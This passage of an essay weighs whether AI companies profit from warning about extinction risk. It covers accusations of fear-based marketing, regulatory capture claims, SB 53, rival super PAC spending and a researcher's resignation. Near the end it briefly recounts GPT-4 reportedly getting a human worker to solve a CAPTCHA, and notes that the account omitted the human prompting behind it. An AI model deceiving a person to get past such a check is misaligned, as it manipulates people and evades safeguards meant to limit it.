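The table's two rows give very different results, so it matters whether AI companies gain or lose by warning people. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that they gain, because a warning of extinction advertises an extraordinarily powerful product. In April 2026, after Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model could get past sophisticated computer security, Altman accused the company of marketing the model through fear, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman competes with Anthropic and had signed the 2023 statement on extinction himself.

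Another version of the charge is that companies want rules their smaller competitors cannot afford. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei rejected this. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed that year, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. This exempts most start-ups from those duties, which counts against the accusation, at least for this law.

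Warnings can also hurt AI companies, because they provoke politicians such as Sacks and give the public reasons to dislike the industry. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Amodei agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but denied that warnings were the main cause, blaming decades-old distrust of companies and governments. If he is right, warnings hurt companies less than they seem to, which makes them weaker evidence of sincerity. Warnings may not hold attention well either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health raised more concern than extinction did. Investors may react differently from the public, and no one has published a comparable test on them.

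In 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he feared that AI would wipe out humanity. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) treats such predictions as self-promotion disguised as self-criticism, and complains that Coxon offered little detail and no evidence. The charge of self-promotion is weak against someone who has given up his job, although he gained an audience by doing so. The complaint about detail is fair, because his sincerity doesn't explain how AI would wipe out humanity. Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI, so alarm among ten of its employees is much weaker evidence than alarm among ten researchers chosen at random.

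Both sides now have financial backing. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, their executives and investors gave more than 180 million dollars to political groups before the midterm elections. Much of it went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections. One network, Leading the Future, gets money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs with such backing as trying to block state AI rules. Anthropic has funded a rival network, Public First, and Amodei personally gave 1 million dollars to a super PAC that favours safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

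The two networks spent 50.7 million dollars in the primaries, according to The Intercept's count, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent 21.3 million of it for or against Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York and lost his primary in June. Anyone who dismisses warnings because Anthropic profits from them should also dismiss reassurances from investors who profit from a lack of regulation.

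Some arguments from motive concern psychology rather than money. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of recorded debates about AI risk, includes speakers who blame complacency on denial and self-censorship, and one who attributes the fear of extinction to men's anxiety about status. Neither explanation settles whether AI is dangerous, since a belief can be true or false whatever its psychological cause.

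Checking a claim is usually more productive than guessing at motives. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 described the model getting a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, but Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that the document left out the prompts and interventions people had used to help it. That is a good reason to discount the story, whatever OpenAI's motive for telling it. Claims by critics of the distraction argument can be checked in the same way. Risto Uuk, one of the seven researchers behind the reconstruction, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Readers who find that suspicious can look up which bills Newsom signed.
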